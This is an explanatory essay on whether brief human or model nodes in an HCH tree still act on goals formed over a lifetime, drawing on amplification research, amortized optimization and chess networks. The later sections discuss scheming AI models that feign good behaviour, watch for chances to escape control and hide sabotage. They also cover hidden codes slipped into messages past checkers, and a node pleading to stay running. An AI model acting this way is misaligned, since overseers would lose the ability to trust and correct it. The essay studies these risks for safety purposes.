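# Do brief human thinkers in an HCH tree still act on goals formed over a lifetime?

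## What HCH is and why its workers have little time

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. In it, a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of himself, who may split those parts again and hand them to further copies, forming a tree. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, just as the tree contains smaller trees. Researchers took an interest in HCH because it gives a fairly exact meaning to "what this person would conclude with far more thinking than one person can do", and because a machine might learn to imitate it.

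Paul Christiano defined HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post first published in January 2016. He imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew at the time to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

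An earlier essay of his on the website Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*, has the same idea in symbols. Let $J$ be any function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let $R^J$ be the function that gives Hugh's own answers when he may call $J$ as often as he likes. $R^J$ ought to be at least as good as $J$, since Hugh can always just repeat what $J$ told him. Hugh's considered judgment is then a function that this step no longer changes:

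$$J = R^J$$

At least one such function always exists if it may answer partly at random, but there can be several, some of them strange. cousin_it, a commenter on Christiano's post, suggested one that gives every question the same "universal answer", which brainwashes Hugh into passing it on. Christiano agreed that the definition singles out one function only if every chain of questions ends, and that ruling out bad solutions would take work.

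If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested the natural fix, which is for Hugh to answer whatever he can and split a question only when it is too complicated for him. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three smaller results, and ask for each of those separately. The copy working on the first may need smaller results still. Eventually some copy gets a result he can prove directly, and the copies pass their proofs back up.

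### One question on its way down and up

The same approach works, at least in theory, for an everyday question. Suppose Hugh can work from anywhere and wants to know whether to move to Bristol or Porto, and each copy of him has fifteen minutes.

The Hugh at the top reads the question and sees that he can't answer it in the time he has, so he writes down three smaller questions. How much money would I have left each month in each city? How often could I see my parents? Would I be happy somewhere I don't speak the language?

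A fresh copy of Hugh gets the question about money. He also splits it into smaller questions, including what it costs to rent a two-bedroom flat in Porto. The copy who receives that question answers it without help, spending ten minutes on property listings and replying with a figure and a warning that it is based on only twenty advertisements. The copy above him combines the rent with answers about tax and pay, and sends up one number for each city.

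The copy who gets the question about language answers from memory instead of looking anything up. He remembers how lonely he was during a year abroad in his twenties, when he could follow about half of what people said to him. Within four minutes he has written "probably not, for the first two years".

The Hugh at the top now has all three answers. Porto is cheaper, Bristol is closer to his parents, and he would be lonely in Porto for a while. He chooses Bristol. To do so, he uses his own judgment of how much money a visit to his parents is worth, which isn't in any of the three answers. He certainly formed that judgment before the last fifteen minutes.

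Each worker in such a tree is a *node*, which handles one question and then stops. A *brief thinker* is a human node with minutes or hours to spend.

### Where the fifteen minutes come from

Christiano's definition of HCH sets no time limit. His earlier essay gave the person "a few days" for each question and treated time as something the scheme needs. Christiano wrote that a four-year-old who could consult copies of himself would still have poor views on political economy, and that an adult with only seconds per question would not do well either. Commenters on the HCH post made the time limit explicit. Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the human $h$ and the time $t$ that each copy gets. cousin_it asked what a tree could do with one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels, which comes to about 1.1 billion people and some three million years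 of work. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity. cousin_it doubted this, because one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

The fifteen-minute figure comes from Ought, a non-profit that set out to test whether this kind of arrangement works. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with what a person can answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. That covers quite a lot, though probably not a question about a field of physics the person has never heard of. The person then gets 100 assistants who are "just as capable and motivated as you are", who also have fifteen minutes each, and who run so fast that their answers appear immediately. Each assistant gets 100 assistants too. With these two levels of assistants, 10,101 people work for a total of about 2,500 hours.

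*Factored cognition* means breaking learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. HCH is the extreme case, in which the tree may grow without limit. How capable a tree of brief thinkers can be depends on whether hard thinking can be divided this way, which is an open question. Someone who studies a subject for three years develops an intuition for it that may not fit into any number of fifteen-minute notes.

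Ought's main reason for making the pieces so short was practical. It wanted machine learning to help with deliberation, which required records of people deliberating that a model could train on. The only concrete way it knew to get them was to have people think in explicit steps, each in a narrow context. A person who mulls something over for a month leaves no such record, because most of the work happens in his head.

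This is also why Ought worried about whether the clock should run while a worker waits for subanswers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats subanswers as if they came back instantly, because otherwise the top worker's fifteen minutes would have to cover the whole tree. Real people have to wait, but stopping the clock for them would give them extra time to think, which would break one of the project's key constraints. Ought's preferred fix is to have one person handle the question up to the first subquestion and a second person take over when the answer arrives, with only written notes passing between them. Ought accepts that this loses whatever the first person had built up in his head.

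Later writers also argued that the short time limit helps safety, because a worker who computes so little has no room to form and pursue a goal of his own. This argument is separate from the reasons above, since someone can want short tasks for the sake of the training data and have no view on the safety argument.

### How models come to stand where the people stood

Nobody can copy Hugh, but one might train a model to give the answers that the tree would give. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method for this called *iterated amplification*. A human expert $H$ works with several copies of a model $X$. $H$ takes a question, thinks of a subquestion, gets an answer from $X$, thinks of another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer. $X$ then trains on the questions and the final answers. At first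 $X$ answers at random, so its answers don't help $H$, and it learns only the simple answers that $H$ can give alone. $H$ can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, $X$ learns the harder answers, and the process repeats. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. It does not have to reason as the team would, because the tree served only to produce training data.

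Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the method using the example of a personal assistant. A first model learns to do the job roughly as a human assistant would. In the amplification step, the human gives one copy of the model the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget, then combines the results into better work than one person could manage. In the distillation step, a new model learns to reproduce that work quickly, and its copies become the helpers in the next round.

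To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, $H'$, to predict which subquestion the expert will ask next and what the expert will answer at the end. $H'$ then generates most of the training data in the expert's place. $X$ learns to stand in for a whole tree, while $H'$ replaces one person in it, which makes $H'$ the more interesting model for the question of brief thinkers. In their experiments, the expert $H$ was a hand-written algorithm rather than a person, and it split up questions from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. $X$ learned all five, which is good evidence that the training loop can work, though Christiano and colleagues say this doesn't show whether people can split up real questions.

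There is a simpler way to do this with language models. In *factored decomposition*, one of the methods in *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, a model breaks a question into subquestions and then answers each one in a new context, so that the model working on one does not see the rest. Ought's 2022 primer on factored cognition also applies the idea to language models, in the hope that explicit reasoning will be easier for people to supervise. A model that takes the human's place at a node in either way is a *model node*.

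### What a node has and what it lacks

The worker at a node has a question, a time limit (fifteen minutes, for example), and the answers to any subquestions they ask. In Ought's taxonomy, the worker's screen shows little besides the question at the top, the subquestions and their answers below it, and a space for the reply.

A human node also has everything that was in the person's head at the moment of copying. By definition, the machine replies as Hugh would, and Hugh's replies depend on what he knows and cares about. In Christiano's earlier essay, the person and the surroundings stay the same from one question to the next, so that "it's the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question each time. Every copy therefore starts with the same memories, habits, loyalties and grudges.

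A node has no memory of what the other nodes did. The copy who priced flats in Porto doesn't know that another copy was thinking about his parents or, unless the question mentions it, that anyone is planning to move. He stops once he has replied, and the next copy doesn't remember having been him. Some versions relax this a little. Ought's taxonomy includes one in which a node can send follow-up questions to a node that has already answered, and another in which a node can call up a record of the whole tree and have it checked for mistakes. Even in those versions, information from other nodes arrives as written messages or records, while what comes from the person's past is already in his head.

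Christiano and colleagues say that this past partly shapes the tree's answers. They sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a city's transit system, with subquestions about construction costs, delays, and who would gain or lose. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, that no subquestion about construction costs can settle. They hope that $X$ will learn the human's value judgments along with the human's skill.

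Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps the people it serves to find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control. This is broader than the sense in many earlier discussions, which often meant something like respecting an off-switch. A corrigible assistant can be wrong about what Hugh wants, but it will try to find out and won't get in his way when he corrects it. A human node can be corrigible too. A copy of Hugh behaves corrigibly if he honestly tries to help the copy that asked and flags what he is unsure of.

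*Value drift* is a change in a person's or system's values that the person or system would not have endorsed beforehand. A tree can drift as a whole even if nobody in it changes their values. In an example from Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), the person in charge wants YouTube to earn more. One group of helpers proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know that the goal is higher earnings, raises it by counting every view three times. Zhu also grants that after a hundred layers of delegation, the last helper may be working from a badly distorted version of what the first person cared about. Christiano hoped that corrigible agents would keep noticing and correcting such drift.

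That kind of drift starts with the messages between nodes. A goal that Hugh already had doesn't need a message to reach a node, because every copy of him starts with it. Can someone with fifteen minutes still act on aims and strategies that took him forty years to form? If he can, how much safety does the time limit provide?

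## Thinking now and drawing on past learning

In the Porto example, the copy of Hugh who priced flats had to go and find the prices, while the copy who remembered a lonely year abroad hardly had to think, because Hugh had drawn the lesson from that year long before anyone asked.

Beren Millidge named these two ways of working in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). *Direct optimization* means searching for the best answer when the question arrives, as a chess program does when it plays out thousands of continuations before each move. *Amortized optimization* means learning from many earlier problems and their solutions, and applying what was learned to a new one.

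Both are easy to write down. Let $q$ be a question, $a$ a possible answer, and $U(a, q)$ a measure of how good that answer is. A direct optimizer computes

$$a_{\text{direct}}(q) = \arg\max_{a}\, U(a, q)$$

This search starts only once $q$ is known, so more time lets it cover more answers. An amortized optimizer has a policy $\pi_\theta$, which is a function from questions to answers with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

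$$a_{\text{amortized}}(q) = \pi_{\hat\theta}(q), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(q', a') \sim D}\big[L(a', \pi_\theta(q'))\big]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of earlier questions $q'$ with good answers $a'$, and $L$ measures how far the policy's answer is from the good one. There is a search in this formula too, but it is a search for good parameters, and it ends before $q$ arrives. After that, answering is just a matter of evaluating a function. (Millidge wrote the mathematics for a narrower statistical problem. A reader who found it confusing suggested a simpler pair of formulas in the comments, and these follow that suggestion.)

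$U$ appears in the first formula but not the second. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) calls a model *fully amortized* if it produces its answers without accessing the objective. A person can be like this too. The copy of Hugh who wrote "probably not" about Porto acted on a view of what makes his life go well without having to spell it out.

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described amortization as doing computation upfront so that later answers come quickly. In an example from Amos, a trained network handles a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes eight seconds. People seem to do something similar. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, found signs that people reuse an earlier answer when a harder, related question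 comes up.

A commenter on Millidge's post gave an example from language models. A developer can have a model write a hundred replies, score them and send the best, which is direct optimization. The developer can also use the scores to train the model beforehand, so that its first reply is already good.

Direct and amortized optimizers differ most in how they benefit from extra computing power. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, however strange, while an amortized optimizer only gets closer to the kind of solution in its data. Millidge concluded that a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized one mostly stays near what it learned and may fail on questions unlike the ones it learned from. For a brief thinker, a fifteen-minute limit restricts only the direct part, the search for an answer, and leaves plenty of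 time to use an answer that took years to learn.

### Strong chess without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used chess to test how much searching a system can do in advance. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish 16, the leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 8,864 days, or just over 24 years.

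They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network that language models use) to predict those estimates. The program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It does not play out the opponent's replies.

In 2024 this network reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz chess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

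Ruoss and colleagues describe this rating as grandmaster level, but against other programs on the same site the network rated only 2299. They suggest several reasons, including that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because they think it goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings are well above ratings from games at a real board, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

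The network also remained weaker than Stockfish, the program it learned from. At 50 milliseconds per move, Stockfish rated 2713 against programs, about 400 points above the network, and a player with that lead should score roughly nine points out of ten. A good deal of search can therefore be trained into a network beforehand, though in 2024 not all of it was. Newer networks do better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller network, with 191 million parameters, that rated 2466 in a tournament where the 2024 network rated 2299, and it used about a third of the computation per move.

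"Without search" is not quite accurate, since picking the best of thirty or so scores is itself a small direct optimization, one move deep. But this makes little difference. When Monroe and colleagues had their network name a move in a single evaluation, without scoring the alternatives one by one, it still reached a rating of 2374.

The 2024 network receives only the current position and has no record of its earlier moves, so it starts afresh on every move, much as a new copy of Hugh does on every question. It still wins games, because the same learned scores favour winning each time.

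When a position is so good that several moves all get the top score, the program may start on one way of giving checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and occasionally fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%. The program starts afresh on each move, so it keeps its preference for winning, which is in the parameters, but loses any plan that existed only while it was choosing the previous move.

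### Where the two kinds mix

Several commenters thought Millidge had separated the two kinds of system too sharply. Few capable systems are purely one kind or the other, as Millidge's own post acknowledges. People rely mostly on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are tired, but can plan deliberately when something is new and important enough. One reader compared this to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. The strongest game-playing programs combine the two by design. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a follow-up post, points out that a learned policy can give a search a good place to start, and the search can produce better data for training the policy.

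There are good numbers on this combination, again from chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days and then measured how well it played with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (learned policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

These ratings come from matches against Stockfish at fixed settings, so they aren't comparable to the Lichess figures. The first hundred searches add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 137.

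Search clearly helps a lot here, but it relies throughout on the learned network to suggest moves and evaluate the positions they lead to. Similarly, someone with fifteen minutes to think considers the options that happen to occur to him and compares them using preferences he already had.

Another objection was that a learned policy might contain a search of its own. Millidge thought this would be hard for current networks, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers and have no obvious way to branch and backtrack. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. Another pointed out that language models take their own output as input, so they can work through a problem in writing even if a single pass is too short.

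The chess evidence favours the commenters, at least partly. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, with the engine's search switched off. They used puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. Leela's network has separate internal values for each square of the board, so they could overwrite one square's values with those from a slightly altered position and see how this affected the chosen move.

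The square where the player's *next* piece would land, after the opponent had replied, mattered far more than almost all the others. Overwriting it in one of the later layers did as much damage, on average, as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. A simple statistical probe could also read that later move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and for more than one line of play.

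This is more limited than the open-ended search that Stockfish runs, and it happens only in some positions. But it shows that a system described as "amortized" because of how it acquired its answers can still do something like planning internally. The evidence for language models is less consistent. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden planning settles in an identifiable place only in some models and at some sizes.

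The same chess network also shows a stored preference overriding fresh computation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the network's top-ranked move at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead was still working normally.

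Sandmann and colleagues suspected the cause was a learned preference for safe play, which works well in ordinary games. When they shifted the network's internal values against that preference, it solved 71.7% of those puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 more than before but got 129 wrong that it had previously solved. They tested the cause in only one network, but this is fairly direct evidence that a system can work out one answer and give another because of a disposition from its training.

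Another comment on Millidge's post describes the opposite possibility from hidden search. A system may have learned so many useful rules of thumb that it behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, without searching for ways to reach it. If so, one can't conclude that a worker has no goal just because he has no time to search.

### What a lifetime can store

After forty years, a person has several kinds of things to draw on, and they matter in different ways. For example, a doctor with 28 years in practice might have ten minutes with a 34-year-old woman who has had headaches for three weeks.

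The doctor knows which symptoms suggest something dangerous, and that headaches like these very rarely come from a tumour. Knowledge like this serves whatever purpose its owner has. It would be just as useful to a doctor who wanted to scare the patient into paying for tests.

She also has *habits*, actions that a familiar cue sets off. She takes the woman's blood pressure and looks at the backs of her eyes before she has really decided to. She'd take the blood pressure even if a nurse had done it five minutes earlier.

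A *strategy* is a way of getting something, and the doctor has many. She asks early on what the woman is afraid of, because she has learned that patients otherwise mention their fear only in the ninth minute. It turns out that the woman's aunt died of a brain tumour. If patients stopped answering that question honestly, the doctor would find another way to learn what they feared.

Then she orders a brain scan, although she would tell a student that it was unlikely to show anything. Fifteen years ago a patient made a formal complaint against her, the inquiry took a year, and she has badly wanted to avoid another ever since. She doesn't think about the complaint during these ten minutes. The scan just seems sensible to her. Her wish to avoid complaints is a *goal* in the strict sense, an aim that steers what she does across new situations.

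In her usual work, this goal would look the same as a habit of ordering scans, but an observer could tell them apart by watching her somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose the clinic introduces video appointments, which she has never held before and so has no habits for. On the first day she asks whether anyone records the calls, writes twice her usual notes, and sends a child with an ordinary rash to a specialist. All three actions protect her from complaints, and each took her a few seconds to choose.

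A similar test separates the goal from the strategies that serve it. If a new law made complaints impossible and she stopped ordering needless scans, then ordering them had been a strategy rather than the goal.

The distinction is not always this clear. Perhaps the doctor has no single aim, only a general unease that nudges many small decisions the same way. The commenter's point about rules of thumb suggests that enough of these nudges would look like a goal in most circumstances. The difference would show only in situations very unlike any she had met before, where the nudges might no longer all favor the same outcome.

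A *lifetime-amortized goal* is an aim, value or strategy that a person has formed through years of learning and can now act on without deliberating again. It needn't be selfish. The doctor also wants the woman to get better, a wish that took just as long to form and works just as fast.

A person with a stored goal still needs a way to reach it. The doctor can protect herself from complaints in ten minutes because she already knows how scans, notes and referrals help. Even if she badly wanted to bring down the health ministry, ten minutes with a headache patient would not help her unless she had worked out beforehand how to use the time. A time limit therefore restrains a stored goal less when the person has also stored a strategy than when she has to invent one on the spot.

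### Counting the hours

Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of how much past each copy of Hugh brings with him. If he is awake for sixteen hours a day, then thirty years come to

$$16 \times 365 \times 30 = 175{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

That is about 700,000 times as long as a fifteen-minute task.

Now take a whole tree, in which every node above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the root:

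$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 111{,}111 \text{ nodes}$$

At fifteen minutes each, the thinkers work for about 27,778 hours in total, less than a sixth of the waking life they all share. Adding a sixth level would raise the total to about 278,000 hours, more than that waking life.

The word "shares" matters more than the fraction, because adding nodes adds fresh thinking without adding any new past.

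These hours illustrate the point but do not measure optimization. Hugh spent many of them queueing, watching television or doing things he already knew how to do, and one bad year may have shaped his aims more than the next ten.

The chess network that Braun trained shows how badly such a count can mislead. Its training games involved an estimated 100 billion search steps, a million times the 100,000 it could use on a single move. The fresh search still raised the network's rating by nearly 1,600 points, far more than that ratio would suggest. Training also contributed to this gain, because every step of the fresh search relied on judgments learned in training. For Hugh, we have no ratings with and without his fifteen minutes of thought to compare.

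## The argument from short working time and the objection to it

The argument that a tree is safe because its workers have so little time has no standard written version. Reconstructed as plainly as possible, this *local-computation argument* runs as follows:

1. Each node works on its question only briefly and then stops.
2. Pursuing a goal of one's own takes extended computation.
3. Nodes exchange only messages about the task, so they can't pool their short working times to pursue something together.
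4. Therefore no node pursues a goal of its own, and neither does any group of nodes.

Premise 1 is true by design, since whoever runs the tree sets the time limit. Premise 3 is less certain, because a reply about rents in Porto could also contain hints, flattery or even a code for the next Hugh to read. Short messages in a fixed format would make these harder to include, so we can assume for now that premise 3 holds.

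Premise 2 is intuitively sensible. Most people picture a dangerous worker as someone who decides what he wants, studies the people around him, makes a plan and revises it when something goes wrong. Nobody gets far with that in fifteen minutes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) similarly hypothesizes that penalizing a trained model's running time makes it less likely to learn to run searches of its own. But it also says that training probably does more of the work beforehand instead, leaving the model with ready-made rules of thumb. Time pressure therefore replaces direct optimization with amortized optimization, which supports premise 2 only if "pursuing a goal" means searching afresh for ways to reach it.

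The *symmetry objection* is that a short working time doesn't remove the goals a worker already had, whether the worker is a person who picked them up over forty years or a model that picked them up in training. Anyone who worries that a model could act on a hidden aim during one short task should therefore have the same worry about Hugh, or explain why his fifteen minutes are more reassuring than the model's short task.

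### Forming a goal, planning for it and acting on it

"Pursuing a goal" covers several activities, and a time limit affects them very differently. Suppose Hugh has believed for twenty years that people should stop eating meat. One copy of him is asked which of five caterers offers the best value for a city's school lunches.

Hugh could hardly have formed that belief in fifteen minutes of comparing caterers. It took a summer job in a slaughterhouse and several years of arguing with his sister. Small aims can form quickly. For example, he might take a dislike to a caterer whose brochure is full of spelling mistakes and want it to lose. But that aim disappears when he stops work, and copies of him who never saw the brochure won't share it. The time limit nearly prevents large, lasting goals from forming.

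How much the time limit hinders *planning* depends on how complex the plan is. If Hugh wanted to use the tree to get meat out of every school in the country, he would have to work out who had asked the question, what the copy above him would do with the answer, and which wording would get past anyone checking it. He can see only one question, and he still has five caterers to compare, so the time limit hinders him a lot. It would hinder him less if the plan were simple, since some plans take only twenty seconds.

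*Acting* on the belief takes no extra time, so the time limit doesn't prevent it. Hugh notices that one caterer serves bean chilli three days a week. He remembers reading that beans are cheap and healthy, doesn't wonder whether the children will eat them, and ranks that caterer first. He may not realize that he has favoured anyone. A firm preference might even save him a minute by settling a close call.

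Hugh could also have planned in advance. If he knew before the copying that he would be working in a tree, he could have spent a weekend planning and resolved to favour whichever option involves less meat, without ever giving that as the reason. Every copy in the tree of 111,111 nodes would then start with that resolution. Premise 3 wouldn't rule this out either, because copies who remember the same resolution can work towards the same end without exchanging messages about it.

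So premise 2 is roughly true of forming goals, partly true of planning and false of acting. One can repair it by claiming only that forming a large new goal or working out a difficult new plan takes extended computation. But then the argument shows only that no node will pursue a large goal or a difficult plan that it didn't bring with it. Showing that the tree is safe requires a further premise about what Hugh brought with him.

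### How much thinking a hidden aim needs

A defender might answer that acting on a stored aim still takes some thought, particularly if the worker has to hide it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how much. He was studying how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, an AI model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later.

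A schemer has to think about things that an honest model can ignore, and writers on the subject call the burden of this extra thinking "speed costs". The schemer has to work out that performing well serves its aim, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to break away from human control. Any sabotage in the meantime takes further thought, both to carry out and to cover up.

Carlsmith thought that working out the reason to play along is plausibly easy, but that checking whether an opportunity is real could be hard, especially if the overseers stage false ones as traps. He compared this check to deciding whether today is a good day for a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and keep trying to trick people into starting one. Sabotage is harder still, because it requires more than behaving normally. A spy on the Manhattan Project could pass for a loyal employee by doing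 his job, but to damage the project he would have had to do something suspicious without being caught.

To put a number on the easiest part, Carlsmith imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If working out the reason to play along takes ten of those steps, its share is about

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

He compared this with what a schemer might save by having a simpler goal than an honest model. He estimated that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concluded that the extra thinking probably outweighs the saving, which counts against training producing schemers. But he called the calculation "very initial and hazy", and thought that other influences on training could easily outweigh both effects.

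Carlsmith was asking whether an extra 0.1% of computation would make a difference in training. The local-computation argument depends instead on whether the extra thinking fits into the time available, and it seems to fit easily. A thousandth of fifteen minutes is 0.9 seconds. This figure is rough, because Hugh isn't a network with 1,000 layers and the ten steps were an assumption. But even if the true share were a hundred times larger, he would need only a minute and a half.

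He may not need even that. Carlsmith points out that a model could "cache" the conclusion that it should do well in training, storing it in memory or in its weights instead of deriving it each time. A stored conclusion takes almost no time to use, though it may take up parameters, just as a stored goal does. Training might also fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, since the conclusion is what produces the good behaviour.

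Checking for the right moment is harder to store, because the answer depends on the circumstances. Hugh can apply a resolution to favour meals with less meat to any question about food. But if he resolved to stay honest until the whole national food budget depended on one answer, he would have to recognize that occasion in fifteen minutes with one question in front of him, and he would probably miss it.

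The time a worker has for a task is also different from how far into the future his goals reach. Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. Giving a model five minutes for a mathematics problem doesn't make it indifferent to whether anyone solves the problem in the sixth minute. Training does discourage longer-term goals to some extent. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century would score poorly, and training would make such letters less likely. But this works only when the longer-term goal makes the answer worse by the trainer's standard, and Hugh's ranking of the caterers could pass as a good one.

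### Ordinary people with a few minutes and a long project

People outside an HCH tree also act on long-held goals when they have little time. For example, a woman spends two minutes in a polling booth. She has voted for the same party since the steelworks in her town closed in 1991, and she marks the first ballot paper in about four seconds. She would vote the same way if the law allowed her only thirty seconds.

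The question on the second ballot paper is whether the county should change how it audits its pension fund. The voter has never heard of the proposal. She looks for the name of her party, doesn't find it, and leaves the paper blank. With a free afternoon, she could have worked out which answer suited what she cares about. The short time changed what she did only where she had no stored answer.

A million people like her can elect a government, even though none of them spent more than two minutes in the booth or spoke to anyone there. This is a collective project that took decades, carried out in very short pieces by people who exchanged no messages while they were doing it. (They had plenty of time to talk beforehand, which is also true of Hugh and himself.)

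An employee's incentives are different on her last day because the firm has few rewards or punishments left to offer her. Suppose an accountant is leaving a firm after nineteen years and has until five o'clock. If she decided in March to take the client list, she can copy it in two minutes. If she is fond of the colleague who will take over her work, she may spend the day writing down where everything is. She didn't form either aim that day, but she can still act on it before she leaves.

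Each node is a copy of Hugh who stops once he has replied, so he has no promotion to seek and no chance to spend money. This removes many selfish motives, which is an argument for short working times. It also removes the reasons for behaving well that depend on having a future, such as fear of dismissal. He still cares about things beyond his own next hour, and these could include the welfare of the original Hugh, who goes on living and could benefit from money, for example.

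The accountant and the voter knew where they would be and had weeks to prepare, but a copy of Hugh might have had no idea that he would wake up in an HCH tree. Existing writing about short-lived copies helps with this case.

### Copies made for an hour's work

An *emulation* is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human, but a few writers have thought carefully about what an economy full of emulations would look like. Their assumptions about copies with very little time are interesting because the writers weren't trying to settle whether HCH is safe.

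Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described an employer who saves an emulated worker at her most rested and alert. Whenever a short task comes up, the employer starts a copy from the saved state, lets it do the task and deletes it. Shulman thought this could multiply productivity severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Each copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved version. He worried that copies who lived longer might have different experiences and come to want different things, so he proposed deleting copies early.

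Shulman argued that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one mind, and replace each copy after a short period of work to prevent any ideological drift. Such a force might protect a liberal constitution, or it might maintain what he called "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In either case, the short working lives keep the original aim intact. This arrangement is very close to HCH, but Shulman's conclusion is almost the opposite of the local-computation argument's. He was interested in what all the copies have in common when they start, while that argument is about what a copy could come up with during its short life.

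In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagined an economy in which short-lived copies called *spurs* do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by the end of it, and many spur tasks take about an hour. A review of the book, *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), mentions working lives of only a few minutes. In a talk about the book, Hanson described a plumber who remembers a leisurely twenty years of working two hours a day. Each day a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, but only one continued to the next day, so he remembers only that copy's work.

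Another example from the talk bears more directly on the symmetry objection. A president wants to invade a country but says the reasons are secret. You and the president each make a copy of yourselves, and both copies go into a sealed safe. The president's copy explains everything to yours. Your copy then sends out a single bit, yes or no, to tell you whether the reasons are good. You can believe the answer because the copy who gave it was you a moment ago.

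This works only if a copy who exists for one conversation still judges by the standards you have built up over your life. HCH depends on the same thing, because the Hugh at the top gets useful answers partly from his copies sharing his sense of what matters. A time limit can't preserve that shared sense while filtering out the aims he would rather not admit to.

These thought experiments show what follows from copying a person, not how real copies would behave. Hanson expects a spur to regard its end much as someone might regard a party he won't remember the next day, but only because a competitive economy would favour people who feel that way. Hugh hasn't been selected for this attitude, so a copy of him who discovers that he has twelve minutes left might be horrified and try to persuade the copy above to keep him running. That would be dangerous behaviour for a node, and he would be acting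 on his wish to stay alive, which is about the oldest wish he has.

### Asking three copies instead of one

If one copy of Hugh might give a bad answer, the obvious precaution is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. How well this works depends on how independent the copies' errors are.

Suppose each copy gives a bad answer 1% of the time, so $p = 0.01$, and the mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of the copies are wrong:

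$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298$$

A group of three that votes fails about 0.03% of the time. If three such groups then vote, the failure rate falls to roughly one in 3.8 million. A large tree could have several layers of voting, so it seems that an imperfect Hugh hardly matters.

Suppose instead that the bad answers come from a flaw all the copies share. One question in a hundred involves meat, and on those questions every copy gives the same bad answer. The three copies are then either all right or all wrong, so the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same rate as a single copy, and asking ten thousand copies would not lower it.

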